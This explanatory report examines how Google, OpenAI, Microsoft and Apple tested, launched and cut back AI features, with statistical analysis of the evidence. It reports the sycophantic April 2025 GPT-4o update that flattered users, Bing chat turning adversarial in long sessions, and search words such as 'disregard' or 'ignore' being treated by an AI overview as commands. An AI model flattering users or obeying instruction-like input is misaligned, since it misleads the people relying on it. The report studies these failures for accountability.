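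A sample of typical queries gives a rate only for queries like those in the sample. Google said that almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, so a sample of typical searches would almost certainly have missed that question. The sample also has to come from searches made before the launch, and Google reported in May 2024 that people with AI Overviews were asking longer and more complex questions.

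In a test on live traffic, a company normally shows the feature to some users, withholds it from others and compares what the two groups do. This captures real behaviour, including queries that no tester thought of. But it misses mistakes that users don't notice, and rare severe errors are unlikely to appear if the test covers only a small share of traffic.

Google also tested AI Overviews and AI Mode on volunteers in Search Labs, and tested AI Mode on what it calls trusted testers. Volunteers know they are using something unfinished, and they are probably keener on AI and more alert to its mistakes than the average searcher, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who never asked for the feature. Google says it tested AI Overviews "extensively" through Labs. This claim appears almost word for word in a copy of Google's paper on the US Justice Department's website, in the March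 2025 edition and in Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). In the March edition, Google also reports "major gains" in factuality and freshness since the Labs experiment began, but gives no figures.

Google was more forthcoming about the kinds of mistake AI Mode makes. In its March 2025 paper, Google warns that AI Mode may confidently present false information "in rare cases", treat two unlike things as equivalent, take on a persona if a user prompts it to, or carry context over from an unrelated question. It may also give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" The list is useful because outsiders can test for each problem, but it doesn't show how common the problems are, beyond the phrase "in rare cases".

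### "On par" with featured snippets

In May 2024, Google claimed that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. This is the closest it has come to publishing an accuracy result for AI Overviews. 9to5Google noted the same day that Google had shared no data to support the claim. Google also didn't say how many answers it tested, how it chose the queries, who graded the answers or what counted as accurate.

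Sample size matters a lot for a claim of equal accuracy because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose graders check 500 overviews and 500 snippets and find that 95% of each are right. The margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 2.7 percentage points. If the true error rate for snippets is 5%, the rate for overviews could be as high as 7.7%, or about 50% more mistakes, and the test could still end in a tie. Google would have had to grade about 14,600 answers of each kind to shrink the margin to half a point. It may well have, since it has run large rating programs for years, but readers can't tell whether it did.

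The queries each feature answered also matter. Google says it designed overviews for more complex questions, which are presumably harder to answer correctly than those that get a snippet. If each feature had the same accuracy on its own queries, overviews would probably be the better system, since they did as well on a harder set. Equal accuracy still wouldn't show whether an overview improves on what the user would otherwise have seen, which for a complex question was often a page of links with no snippet.

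The claim also describes the system as it was in May 2024. Google has changed the underlying model since then, and a parity result for the old model doesn't establish parity for the new one.

### What Google has to explain in the UK

In January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, proposed rules on how Google uses other websites' content in its AI features. It considered asking for numbers, and its draft guidance referred to factuality metrics. According to the CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 2026), Google objected that it already had every incentive to be accurate, that the rule would expose competitively sensitive information to rivals, and that publishers couldn't act on the information, though bad actors could use it to game Google's systems.

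The CMA dropped the metrics. It accepted that AI answers cannot always be completely accurate, and reasoned that publishing a figure for Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare it with other services. That objection is fair when a rule binds one company, but it would not apply if every large provider had to publish. The CMA added that it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. This reason is weaker, because the missing figures are part of the evidence needed to make that comparison.

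The rule's purpose also partly explains the outcome. The rule is meant to help publishers decide whether to let Google use their pages, and an overall accuracy rate helps little with that decision. A regulator focused on the people reading the answers might have given that rate more weight.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* obliges Google to publish the steps it takes to "ensure and measure the factuality" of its AI search features. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA asks Google to include how it deals with factual errors. Google may leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it omitted and why. It can't justify an omission merely by saying it has never disclosed the information before.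 A separate rule on how Google ranks results does not cover its pre-launch testing, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking CR interpretative notes*.

The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply. By 24 November, Google had published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a documentation page for website owners. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the page's topics, which include the checks before a response appears and the evaluation that continues afterwards. This division is consistent with Google applying one threshold to each answer and another to the feature as a whole.

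According to the passages that Schwartz quotes, Google's systems produce AI Overviews on web searches by checking the ranked results for relevance and then giving the model snippets from them as a basis for the overview. This could explain some misread pages. If an article says that rice keeps for several days provided it went into the fridge within an hour, a snippet may include the storage time but omit the condition. The systems choose which supporting links to display by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and diverse sources, so a link under an overview may not lead to the page that best supports the statement.

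Schwartz also notes that Google announced a new model for Search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in November 2026, a couple of days after it began rolling out a core update, which is a broad change to its ranking systems. Google says its AI features are integrated directly with those systems, so Schwartz objected that the two changes probably shouldn't overlap. Google can presumably separate the effects in its own experiments, but an outsider who found better or worse answers that month would struggle to tell which change caused them.

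Google's *Annex 3* (2026), submitted to the CMA that February, argues that the company already gives publishers abundant, free and plainly written information about its ranking criteria. Google is willing to describe the criteria its systems use, but much less willing to publish how often those systems fail.

### From volunteers to everyone

Google had used language models behind the scenes in Search for years before the Labs experiment of 2023. Google (2023) reported using one of them, MUM, in dozens of features, such as finding related topics in videos. Using a model to write answers was a bigger change, and Google introduced it in stages.

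| Stage | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers in Search Labs | May 2023 | March 2025, starting with paying subscribers |
| A small share of other US users | March 2024 | May 2025 |
| General launch in the US | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| Other countries | Six in August 2024, over 100 by the end of October 2024 | India and the UK in July 2025, over 180 more in August 2025 |

In March 2024, Google first tested AI Overviews on people who had not signed up for them. It told the trade publication Search Engine Land that it was showing them on a small share of US searches, for queries where it thought generative AI would be especially helpful, and that it wanted to learn what people outside Labs thought of them. The general launch followed less than two months later.

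AI Overviews spent about a year in Labs before their US launch, and AI Mode spent about eleven weeks. Google may have become more confident by then, or been in more of a hurry. It also seems to apply a lower standard to features people have to click on, which would fit the shorter trial. AI Mode started with the people most likely to want it, since Google said it was responding to "power users" who had asked for AI answers to more of their searches.

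At first, AI Mode generally showed ordinary web results when Google's systems lacked confidence in an answer. Google attributed this to "an abundance of caution in this early testing phase" and expected AI Mode to answer more questions as the system improved and its confidence rose. If AI Mode later answers a larger share of queries, outsiders can't tell from that increase alone whether the model improved enough to clear the original threshold more often or Google relaxed the threshold after the early phase.

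Google doesn't expand every experiment. Web Guide, which uses Gemini to group links by theme instead of summarising them, was still opt-in and limited to the US a year after launch, according to the search consultancy Resoneo (2026). Web Guide leaves every result as a link, so its mistakes should do less harm than a wrong summary. Risk alone therefore doesn't seem to determine how fast Google expands a feature, and demand probably matters more.

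In June 2024, after the first wave of mistakes in AI Overviews, the head of Google Search, Liz Reid, told staff that Google shouldn't hold back features just because they might have occasional problems, and should fix the problems as it found them. She said Google would test extensively but would not always find everything, according to a recording of the meeting obtained by CNBC. This amounts to relying on repairs after launch, and its merits depend on how quickly someone notices a mistake. A pizza recipe with glue in it attracts attention within hours, but a less obvious mistake, such as the rice answer, could stay up for months.

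### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of a launch that its tests supported but that it soon regretted. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People choose to use ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not ask them before changing the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

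OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI wrote in its longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, it believed, they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

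Separate tests could miss this. Suppose three changes each make the model endorse a user's bad idea 3 percentage points more often, and the tests can only detect shifts of 5 points or more. Each change would pass, but the combined model would be 9 points worse. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, and this example doesn't explain why those tests missed the problem.

The offline evaluations, which use fixed questions on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like it. Internal experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.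 OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experienced people, and it later said that going with the numbers was "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped. If 52% of users prefer the flattering version, a test with 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 points and is inconclusive. With 100,000, the margin is 0.3 points, and the company can correctly conclude with near certainty that users prefer the new version. Because the test measured the wrong thing, more data would only have made OpenAI more confident in the launch. A larger sample does help with the separate problem of rare errors.

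Google told the CMA that its thumbs buttons were effective against systemic factual problems, and the CMA agreed that they provide useful information, despite their limitations. The buttons probably do help with mistakes that users recognise. But OpenAI found that user feedback can also favour more agreeable answers, and a search engine could have a similar problem if people give a thumbs up to overviews that confirm what they already believed.

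OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It then watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might also have delayed the discovery if the metrics had stayed favourable and fewer people had complained.

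OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. So it had no firm threshold for how the model treated an ordinary person asking for advice.

The first account blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several default personalities. The second dealt with the launch process itself. OpenAI said it would

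- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the A/B results looked good,
- add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and give hands-on testing more weight,
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version before its release, and
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes address what went wrong, but none sets a numerical threshold for launch. OpenAI promised to act on qualitative warnings but left open how many testers have to object and how strongly. In April, it released the model even though some testers had objected. The volunteer phase may not help much with sycophancy, because volunteers can enjoy flattery as much as other users.

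### Launches held back for quality

Outsiders mostly learn that a company held back a feature when the company had already announced it or begun releasing it. There is no public record of a feature that fails its tests in private, so the known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

In early June 2025, Google paused the expansion of Ask Photos, which uses Gemini to let people search their Google Photos library in ordinary language. Jamie Aspinall, a product manager for Google Photos, wrote on X that the feature's speed, quality and user experience weren't where they needed to be, and that it had reached only very small numbers of people. Google resumed the rollout later that month after changing the design so that simple searches such as "beach" returned results from the older search method straight away, while Gemini kept working in the background on harder ones.

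The staged rollout worked well here, partly because users could easily notice the feature's mistakes. People searching their own photo library often know that the photo exists, so they notice at once when the feature fails to find it. They also notice when it is slow. Someone asking a search engine about rice doesn't already know the answer, so a mistake is harder to notice.

Apple's delay of its new Siri is a rare case where success rates were reported. In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of the voice assistant that would take actions inside apps and draw on personal information, for example to find a parent's flight details in old messages. It advertised the features that autumn, then announced in March 2025 that they would take longer than expected. Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, an Apple executive in charge of Siri, had told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds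 to 80% of the time.

Rates that look this poor can occur even when each component usually works. If a request involves three steps and each one succeeds 93% of the time, the whole request succeeds about 80% of the time. At 87% per step, it succeeds about two-thirds of the time. An assistant that works across several apps therefore needs much more reliable components than one that sets a timer.

Under the cost-based rule, a feature with an 80% success rate breaks even if a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good. At a two-thirds success rate, it breaks even if a failure does twice as much. Failing to find a flight time may do less harm than that, since the user can look it up, but sending a private message to the wrong person could easily do more. The reported range is therefore too low for a general launch, though it might have been enough for a few harmless tasks.

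The figures come from a press report of an internal meeting. Without the list of requests that Apple tested, outsiders cannot tell how hard they were. The report also did not give the success rate that Apple would have accepted. Still, the order of events suggests that 80% was not enough, even for features that Apple had already advertised and had a strong commercial reason to release.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June 2025 that Apple had working versions of its first design for a revamped Siri, but the design could not reach the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to a different architecture. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) cites a news report by Kachwala and Soni that Apple later made a deal to use Gemini, a model from its competitor Google, in the revamped Siri.

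## Search features cut back after launch

Apple could abandon its first design for the new Siri because customers had never used it. Microsoft and Google found some of the worst faults in their AI search features only after release, and have mostly responded by repairing the features in public and restricting them, rather than withdrawing them.

### Long conversations with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, 71% of testers gave the AI answers a thumbs up. The same post reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could start repeating itself and users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended.

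Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations fit how chatbots work. The model receives the conversation so far with each new message, so a hostile reply becomes part of the input for the next one.

Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* describes the Bing chat examples people shared as ranging from gaslighting to accidental racism. Microsoft acted on Friday 17 February, days after media outlets had reported potentially dangerous answers, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session*. It capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation.

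Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. This figure doesn't show how many people the cap affected, because the cap ended conversations after 10 messages, counting each question and each reply as one. It does help explain why problems in long conversations barely showed in the approval rate. Even if every one of those conversations had ended badly, the rate would have fallen by only about one percentage point, assuming people rated all conversations equally often.

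Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". This is plausible because search testers are used to typing a query, grading the result and moving on.

Microsoft could impose the cap without a new model and loosen it in steps. Within five days it raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It then raised them to 10 and 120, and later to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. By the end of March they had reached 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Twenty turns is more than the 15 at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so either the model had improved or Microsoft had become more tolerant. Microsoft announced a fix for replies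 that seemed "defensive or adversarial", but it gave no failure rate for long sessions before or after the fix.

### Rocks and glue

Google began the general US launch of AI Overviews on 14 May 2024, and mistakes started going viral about a week later, according to 9to5Google's *Google seems to be showing AI Overviews much less frequently, data suggests* (2024). The two most famous errors arose at different points in the process.

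The question about how many rocks to eat was so rare that Google's systems must have had almost no record of how people responded to an overview on the subject, but they still showed one. In this data void, retrieval found a satirical article, apparently from the Onion, an American humour site, as Roytburg (2024) noted in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*. Google says the copy it found was on the website of a geological software company. This probably made the mistake more likely, since a humour site's name strongly suggests that an article is a joke, whereas a geology company looks like a good source on rocks.

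The model then summarised what it had found. One version of the answer began "Eating the right rocks can be good for you" and mentioned the minerals in them. Google's rule that overviews should contain only information backed by top web results did not prevent this, because the top result was the joke.

When someone asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, Google's AI overview included the suggestion to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Google attributes the suggestion to a discussion forum. The web has plenty of sensible advice about pizza, so a lack of good material can't have been the cause. People who open a forum thread can usually spot a joke from the replies and tone, but those clues are easily lost when a system extracts one comment and blends it with other sources. Google didn't want to exclude forums altogether because they are often a good source of first-hand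 experience.

Google also said that a "very large number" of the screenshots in circulation were fake. It said that the overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, which were among the most alarming examples, had never appeared. The answers about glue and rocks were real.

Google advised anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. This can confirm that a screenshot is real but can't prove that one is fake, because Google may have changed the result since the screenshot was taken. Only Google's logs could settle most of these cases.

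By 30 May, Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It published a sample of them, and most match a step in the process.

| Google's change | Step it affects | Answer it might have prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview | Triggering | Rocks |
| Less satire and humour among the sources | Retrieval | Rocks, and possibly glue |
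| Less user-generated content where it could mislead | Retrieval | Glue |
| Restrictions on queries where overviews were less helpful | Triggering | Neither, directly |
| Further refinements for health queries | Triggering | Neither |

These changes restrict which queries get an answer and which sources the answer can use. They don't require improving the model's ability to recognise jokes, which would presumably have taken longer.

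Google wrote that it doesn't "fix" queries one by one and prefers changes that also help with queries it hasn't seen. The glue answer shows why that is difficult. Roytburg recounts that The Verge later asked Google how much glue to put on a pizza and got the same advice, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original mistake. A limit on forum posts couldn't prevent this, because the source was a news site. By 12 June, Fortune's reporters no longer got any overview when they searched for combinations of pizza, cheese and glue, which could mean that Google had dealt with the subject individually after all.

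### When the cutback began

Much of the press coverage that June described Google as retreating in embarrassment. The evidence came from BrightEdge, a search marketing company that had been tracking AI answers since late 2023. *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* (Goodwin, 2024) reported BrightEdge's finding that the share of queries with an overview had fallen from 84% to under 15%.

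That comparison is misleading because the 84% comes from Google's earlier opt-in experiment and includes summaries that people had to click to open or generate. 9to5Google pointed this out and gave 40–50% as the share when the public launch began. Wired used BrightEdge figures of 27% at launch and 11% afterwards, according to Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* gives a starting point of about 15%. The share fell by between about a quarter and more than four-fifths, depending on which figures are used, although all of them come from BrightEdge.

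Google told reporters that BrightEdge's numbers didn't match its own. It said BrightEdge used a narrow set of queries that didn't represent real search traffic and included people who had opted out of overviews. Google declined to publish its figure, so nobody outside the company can resolve the disagreement.

BrightEdge said Google had been slowly removing "opt-in results" since mid-April, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024). That was about a month before the launch, so ridicule can't have started the decline in how often overviews appeared. BrightEdge guessed that Google wanted to reduce the risk of wrong answers, and Search Engine Roundtable added that overviews were expensive to run and probably brought in less advertising revenue. Google may also have removed the prompts that invite people to click for a summary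 because it was preparing to turn an experiment into a standard feature, in which case the April decline was mostly a redesign.

The drop in June is more likely to have been a response to the scandal. The share of queries with an overview fell from 11% to 7% over the month, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. It fell from 26% to 13% for education queries, from 26% to 9% for shopping and from 14% to almost nothing for entertainment. Citations of the forum site Reddit fell by 86%, and those of the question-and-answer site Quora by more than 99%. If citations had fallen only in proportion to the number of overviews, they would have dropped by about 36%. BrightEdge's sample may be unrepresentative, but a gap that large is good evidence that Google limited user-generated content, as it had said.

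In Goodwin's figures from early June, overviews appeared on 63% of healthcare queries, down from 76% in January. Over the same period, they fell from 36% to below 1% of restaurant queries and from 30% to below 1% of travel queries. This pattern doesn't fit with Google cutting its riskiest answers first, since a bad restaurant tip is unlikely to hurt anyone. Google may have trusted its health answers more because the web has many reliable medical pages, or it may have been considering something other than risk.

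### Liver tests and cancer diets

Health answers caused the next well-documented cutback, nineteen months later. The Guardian investigated these answers, and OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) covers them in an entry dated 2 January 2026 in an international record of AI incidents.

One group of answers concerned liver function tests, which measure substances in the blood that can indicate liver disease. People who searched for the normal range got numbers, but according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, the overview didn't explain that the range depends on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and existing illness. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reported that some of the numbers also differed substantially from accepted medical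 guidance.

Suppose an overview gives 40 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme, but the testing laboratory uses 33 for women. A woman with a result of 37 could read the overview, conclude she was healthy and skip a follow-up appointment. Liver disease can progress without obvious symptoms, so she might not discover the mistake for years.

Another overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could increase the risk of death, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The pancreas helps digest food, and patients often struggle to keep their weight up. The investigation also found wrong information about tests for women's cancers, according to TechSpot.

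Google hasn't explained how its system produced these answers. The liver test answers probably went wrong because the system summarized a reference table, keeping the numbers but dropping the qualifications printed around them. That doesn't explain the cancer advice as well, because the advice was wrong, not just incomplete. Low-fat eating is common advice for other conditions, so one guess is that the system took advice meant for those patients and applied it to cancer patients.

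By Sunday 11 January, nine days after the OECD entry's date, Google had removed overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the equivalent question about liver function tests (LFTs). Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) stressed that only specific phrases were affected. At first, the Guardian could still get an overview by searching for "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range". According to TechBriefly (2026), TechCrunch found within hours of the Guardian's article that none of these searches produced an overview, though Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode. Users who accepted could presumably still get an AI-written range.

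Google wouldn't comment on individual removals. It said that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. Google didn't make this claim about every example, and it published neither the number of examples nor the standard its clinicians applied.

Still, the defence may be partly true, which shows a gap in the usual measures. An answer that correctly gives one laboratory's range and links to that laboratory's page can pass checks for both accuracy and claim support, even if it leaves out something the reader needs. For a medical query, a grader would also have to consider what a worried person would do after reading the answer.

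When Gizmodo checked the two liver queries the following Tuesday, Google showed short excerpts from websites in place of the overview (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). Such excerpts, which Google also used before AI Overviews, can omit the same conditions. The removal therefore helps only if readers notice that the range comes from a single page, or click through to the rest of it.

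Google left other overviews from the investigation in place, including some on cancer and mental health. It argued that they linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removals but warned that AI health answers could still be wrong or confusing. Sue Farrington of the Patient Information Forum, a health information group, called the removals a good first step.

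Google has also dropped a whole AI feature for health searches, called What People Suggest. The feature launched on mobile phones in the US in March 2025 and grouped comments from sites such as Reddit, Quora and X by theme, so that someone with arthritis could see how others with arthritis exercised. According to KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*, the Guardian reported on 16 March 2026 that Google had removed it, citing three people familiar with the decision.

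Google confirmed the removal but said it was part of a "broader simplification" of the results page and had nothing to do with safety or quality. TechSpot reported that when a Google spokesperson was asked where the company had announced this, they pointed to a November 2025 post that doesn't mention the feature. Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool* called the explanation "a little too convenient". But Google also said it had ended the feature months earlier, possibly before the January investigation. Without an exact date, the January news coverage can't be treated as the cause.

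### Search words treated as commands

On 22 May 2026, three days after Google presented a major redesign of Search, a user on X noticed that a search for "disregard" no longer gave a definition. The AI Overview treated the word as an instruction. In MacRumors' test, described in *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026), the reply was "Understood. Message disregarded", followed by a large blank space. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports similar results with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget", and adding "definition" to the search didn't help.

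Google said only that overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries". These errors probably occurred because a language model receives the company's instructions and the user's query as one sequence of text. The model must use the wording to distinguish commands from material to explain, and a single word such as "ignore" provides very little context.

Triggering the overview was also a mistake. An overview is supposed to add something to Search, which already had a dictionary box, and a dictionary definition is about the hardest thing for a generative feature to improve on. If a correct AI answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one is worth −*b*, and the dictionary box is worth 0.95*b*, then the AI answer has to be right more than 97.5% of the time to be worth showing.

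The fault was intermittent, which may be how it got through testing. A tester who tried each word once could easily have missed it. *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that Engadget staff using a private browsing window got the ordinary definition once and the AI reply the next time. In Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026), one writer saw the problem on a phone but not on a computer, and another saw it on a work account but not a personal one.

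Google promised a fix the same day and said the fault was unrelated to the redesign. Staff at Tom's Guide had also seen it in AI Mode, so the cause was probably something the two features share. More than three weeks later, after a Reddit user had posted an example, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) found that a search for "you mean a lot to me" could still produce the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta wrote that a fix had yet to come, but the article tested affectionate phrases, not the original words. Google never announced a rollback. The mistake was embarrassing but did little harm, since users could still scroll down to dictionary links.

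### Google without AI Mode

Steele (2026) reports in *Google spent months pushing AI mode* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had its worst day ever on the stock market in late October 2026. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, had told investors that advertising revenue related to AI Mode was weak. He also said he felt "very good" about where AI Mode was heading, and Google was expanding advertising in it.

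Within days, the marketing executive Len Raleigh posted a screenshot of Google's home page without the AI Mode button. Raleigh had seen it in a private browsing window, still had AI Mode in other sessions, and assumed it was a test. On 13 November, Schwartz (2026) reported a second sighting in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*. The search consultant Glenn Gabe had seen a results page without the AI Mode tab or the "Ask anything" box, which lets people ask a follow-up to an AI Overview. The overview itself was still there. Schwartz couldn't reproduce Gabe's result, and neither Steele's colleagues nor Search Engine Roundtable could reproduce Raleigh's.

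Google's reason is not known. Schwartz mentions suspicions that Google was considering cutting back AI Mode because it earned too little, and notes that advertisements in AI Mode earn less than those in ordinary search. He adds that Google has always run tests that hide features from some users. Steele suggests that Google might want to withhold AI Mode from people it can't track and target with advertisements, which would fit a private window.

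To measure a feature's value, a company has to hide it from some users. Google would run the same test whether it planned to withdraw AI Mode, justify spending more on it or improve its revenue forecasts. The screenshots also came from people who follow changes to Search for a living and are far more likely than most users to notice a missing tab. Two sightings in ten days show that a test existed, but not that it was large or new. If Google were withdrawing AI Mode, more and more users would lose it and not get it back.

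### What prompted each change

| Case | Who brought it to public attention | What the company did | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing chat, 2023 | Testers and the press | Capped the length of conversations | Within days of the press reports |
| Rocks and glue, 2024 | Users, mostly through ridicule | Restricted queries and sources | About nine days after the mistakes went viral |
| Liver tests, 2026 | A newspaper and medical experts | Removed overviews for particular queries | Within about nine days of the first report |
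| What People Suggest | Nobody, before Google removed it | Dropped the feature | Unknown |
| "Disregard", 2026 | Users, through ridicule | Promised a fix | Same day for the promise |
| AI Mode tests, 2026 | Search professionals who noticed the test | Hid links to AI Mode from some users | Days after the earnings call, perhaps by coincidence |

Public ridicule quickly exposes errors, but only those anyone can recognise, such as advice to put glue on pizza. The liver answers looked credible, and it took a newspaper with access to specialists to show what was wrong with them. Nine days is a fast response to a news story, but for patients the delay began when the first misleading range appeared, and the published accounts don't give that date.

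This record shows almost no sign of internal measurement, but it probably understates it, because a company that finds a fault through its own data can reduce a feature's reach without telling anyone, while one reacting to a scandal usually has to make a statement. Microsoft had noticed problems with long sessions before it imposed a cap, and something inside Google started the decline of April 2024. Even so, both companies said that public use had revealed problems their own tests had not.

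Unlike with the other triggers, a company can measure revenue on every search without waiting for complaints. Suppose the average search earns 5 cents, with a standard deviation of 50 cents because most searches earn nothing. If a company hides a feature on 10 million searches and compares them with 10 million others, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 50² / 10,000,000), or about 0.04 cents. A 2% loss of revenue is 0.1 cents a search, so it would be clearly detectable. For a search engine with a billion searches a day, 10 million is 1% of a day's traffic. In the earlier example of severe errors, a week at that share of traffic would most likely produce no reports of a severe error.

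## Rollbacks in phones, social apps, maps and video

Apple's notification summaries appear on a phone's lock screen without any query, next to the logo of the app that sent the original alerts. Someone who gets a bad AI Overview, by contrast, has typed a query and can scroll down to the links. The summaries arrived with iOS 18.1 in autumn 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. When an app has sent several alerts, the summary sits on top of the stack, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*.

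### Apple's false headlines

On 13 December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts on some iPhones began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione had not shot himself. Police had arrested him over the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Apple Intelligence, which generated the summary, had launched in the UK only 48 hours earlier, according to TechSpot. The BBC complained only about the Mangione item, so the other two, about Syria and South Korea, were presumably accurate, which would make two-thirds of the summary's statements correct.

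A warning had come in November, before the UK launch, when a journalist at the American news organisation ProPublica pointed out a summary of New York Times alerts that wrongly stated that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. The real headline was about an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court, as Willison (2024), a software developer, noted on his blog. In early January, summaries of BBC alerts wrongly stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before it began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

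A news alert condenses an article and leaves out what people following the news already know. The model then has to shorten the alert without that knowledge. BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* shows the false summary beside a genuine alert, which called Mangione a "CEO shooting suspect" and described an outburst outside court. A four-word summary of that alert might keep only his name and the shooting, losing both the victim and the word "suspect". The model would then have to supply a victim, and may have filled the gap with Mangione himself. This is a guess, because Apple hasn't explained the error, but the Netanyahu summary fits the same pattern, since dropping the word "warrant" turns a legal order into an arrest.

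Combining alerts makes this worse. Details from one alert can end up attached to another, and the chance of an error grows with each item, as it does with each step of a Siri request. If the model gets 2% of items wrong and the errors are independent, 9.6% of five-item summaries will contain at least one mistake.

Willison concluded that nobody should give headlines to a language model without human review. Apple's model, which is small by current standards at about 3 billion parameters, runs on the phone itself. Because it summarizes a different set of alerts for each user, no editor could read the summaries first, so in practice his rule would exclude news from the feature.

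### What Apple's tests had measured

Unusually, Apple had published test results before the launch. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, its technical report of July 2024, describes how full-time graders with degrees in writing-related subjects marked each summary as good, neutral or poor for readability, completeness, faithfulness to the original, format and harmfulness. One poor mark made the whole summary poor. By this standard, 74.9% of notification summaries were good and 10.0% were poor. Apple (2024) reports a sample of 750 summaries for each use, which gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the 10.0%.

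That figure includes clumsy but truthful summaries, so the rate of false ones could be far lower. Apple acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details", which fairly describes what happened to the warrant.

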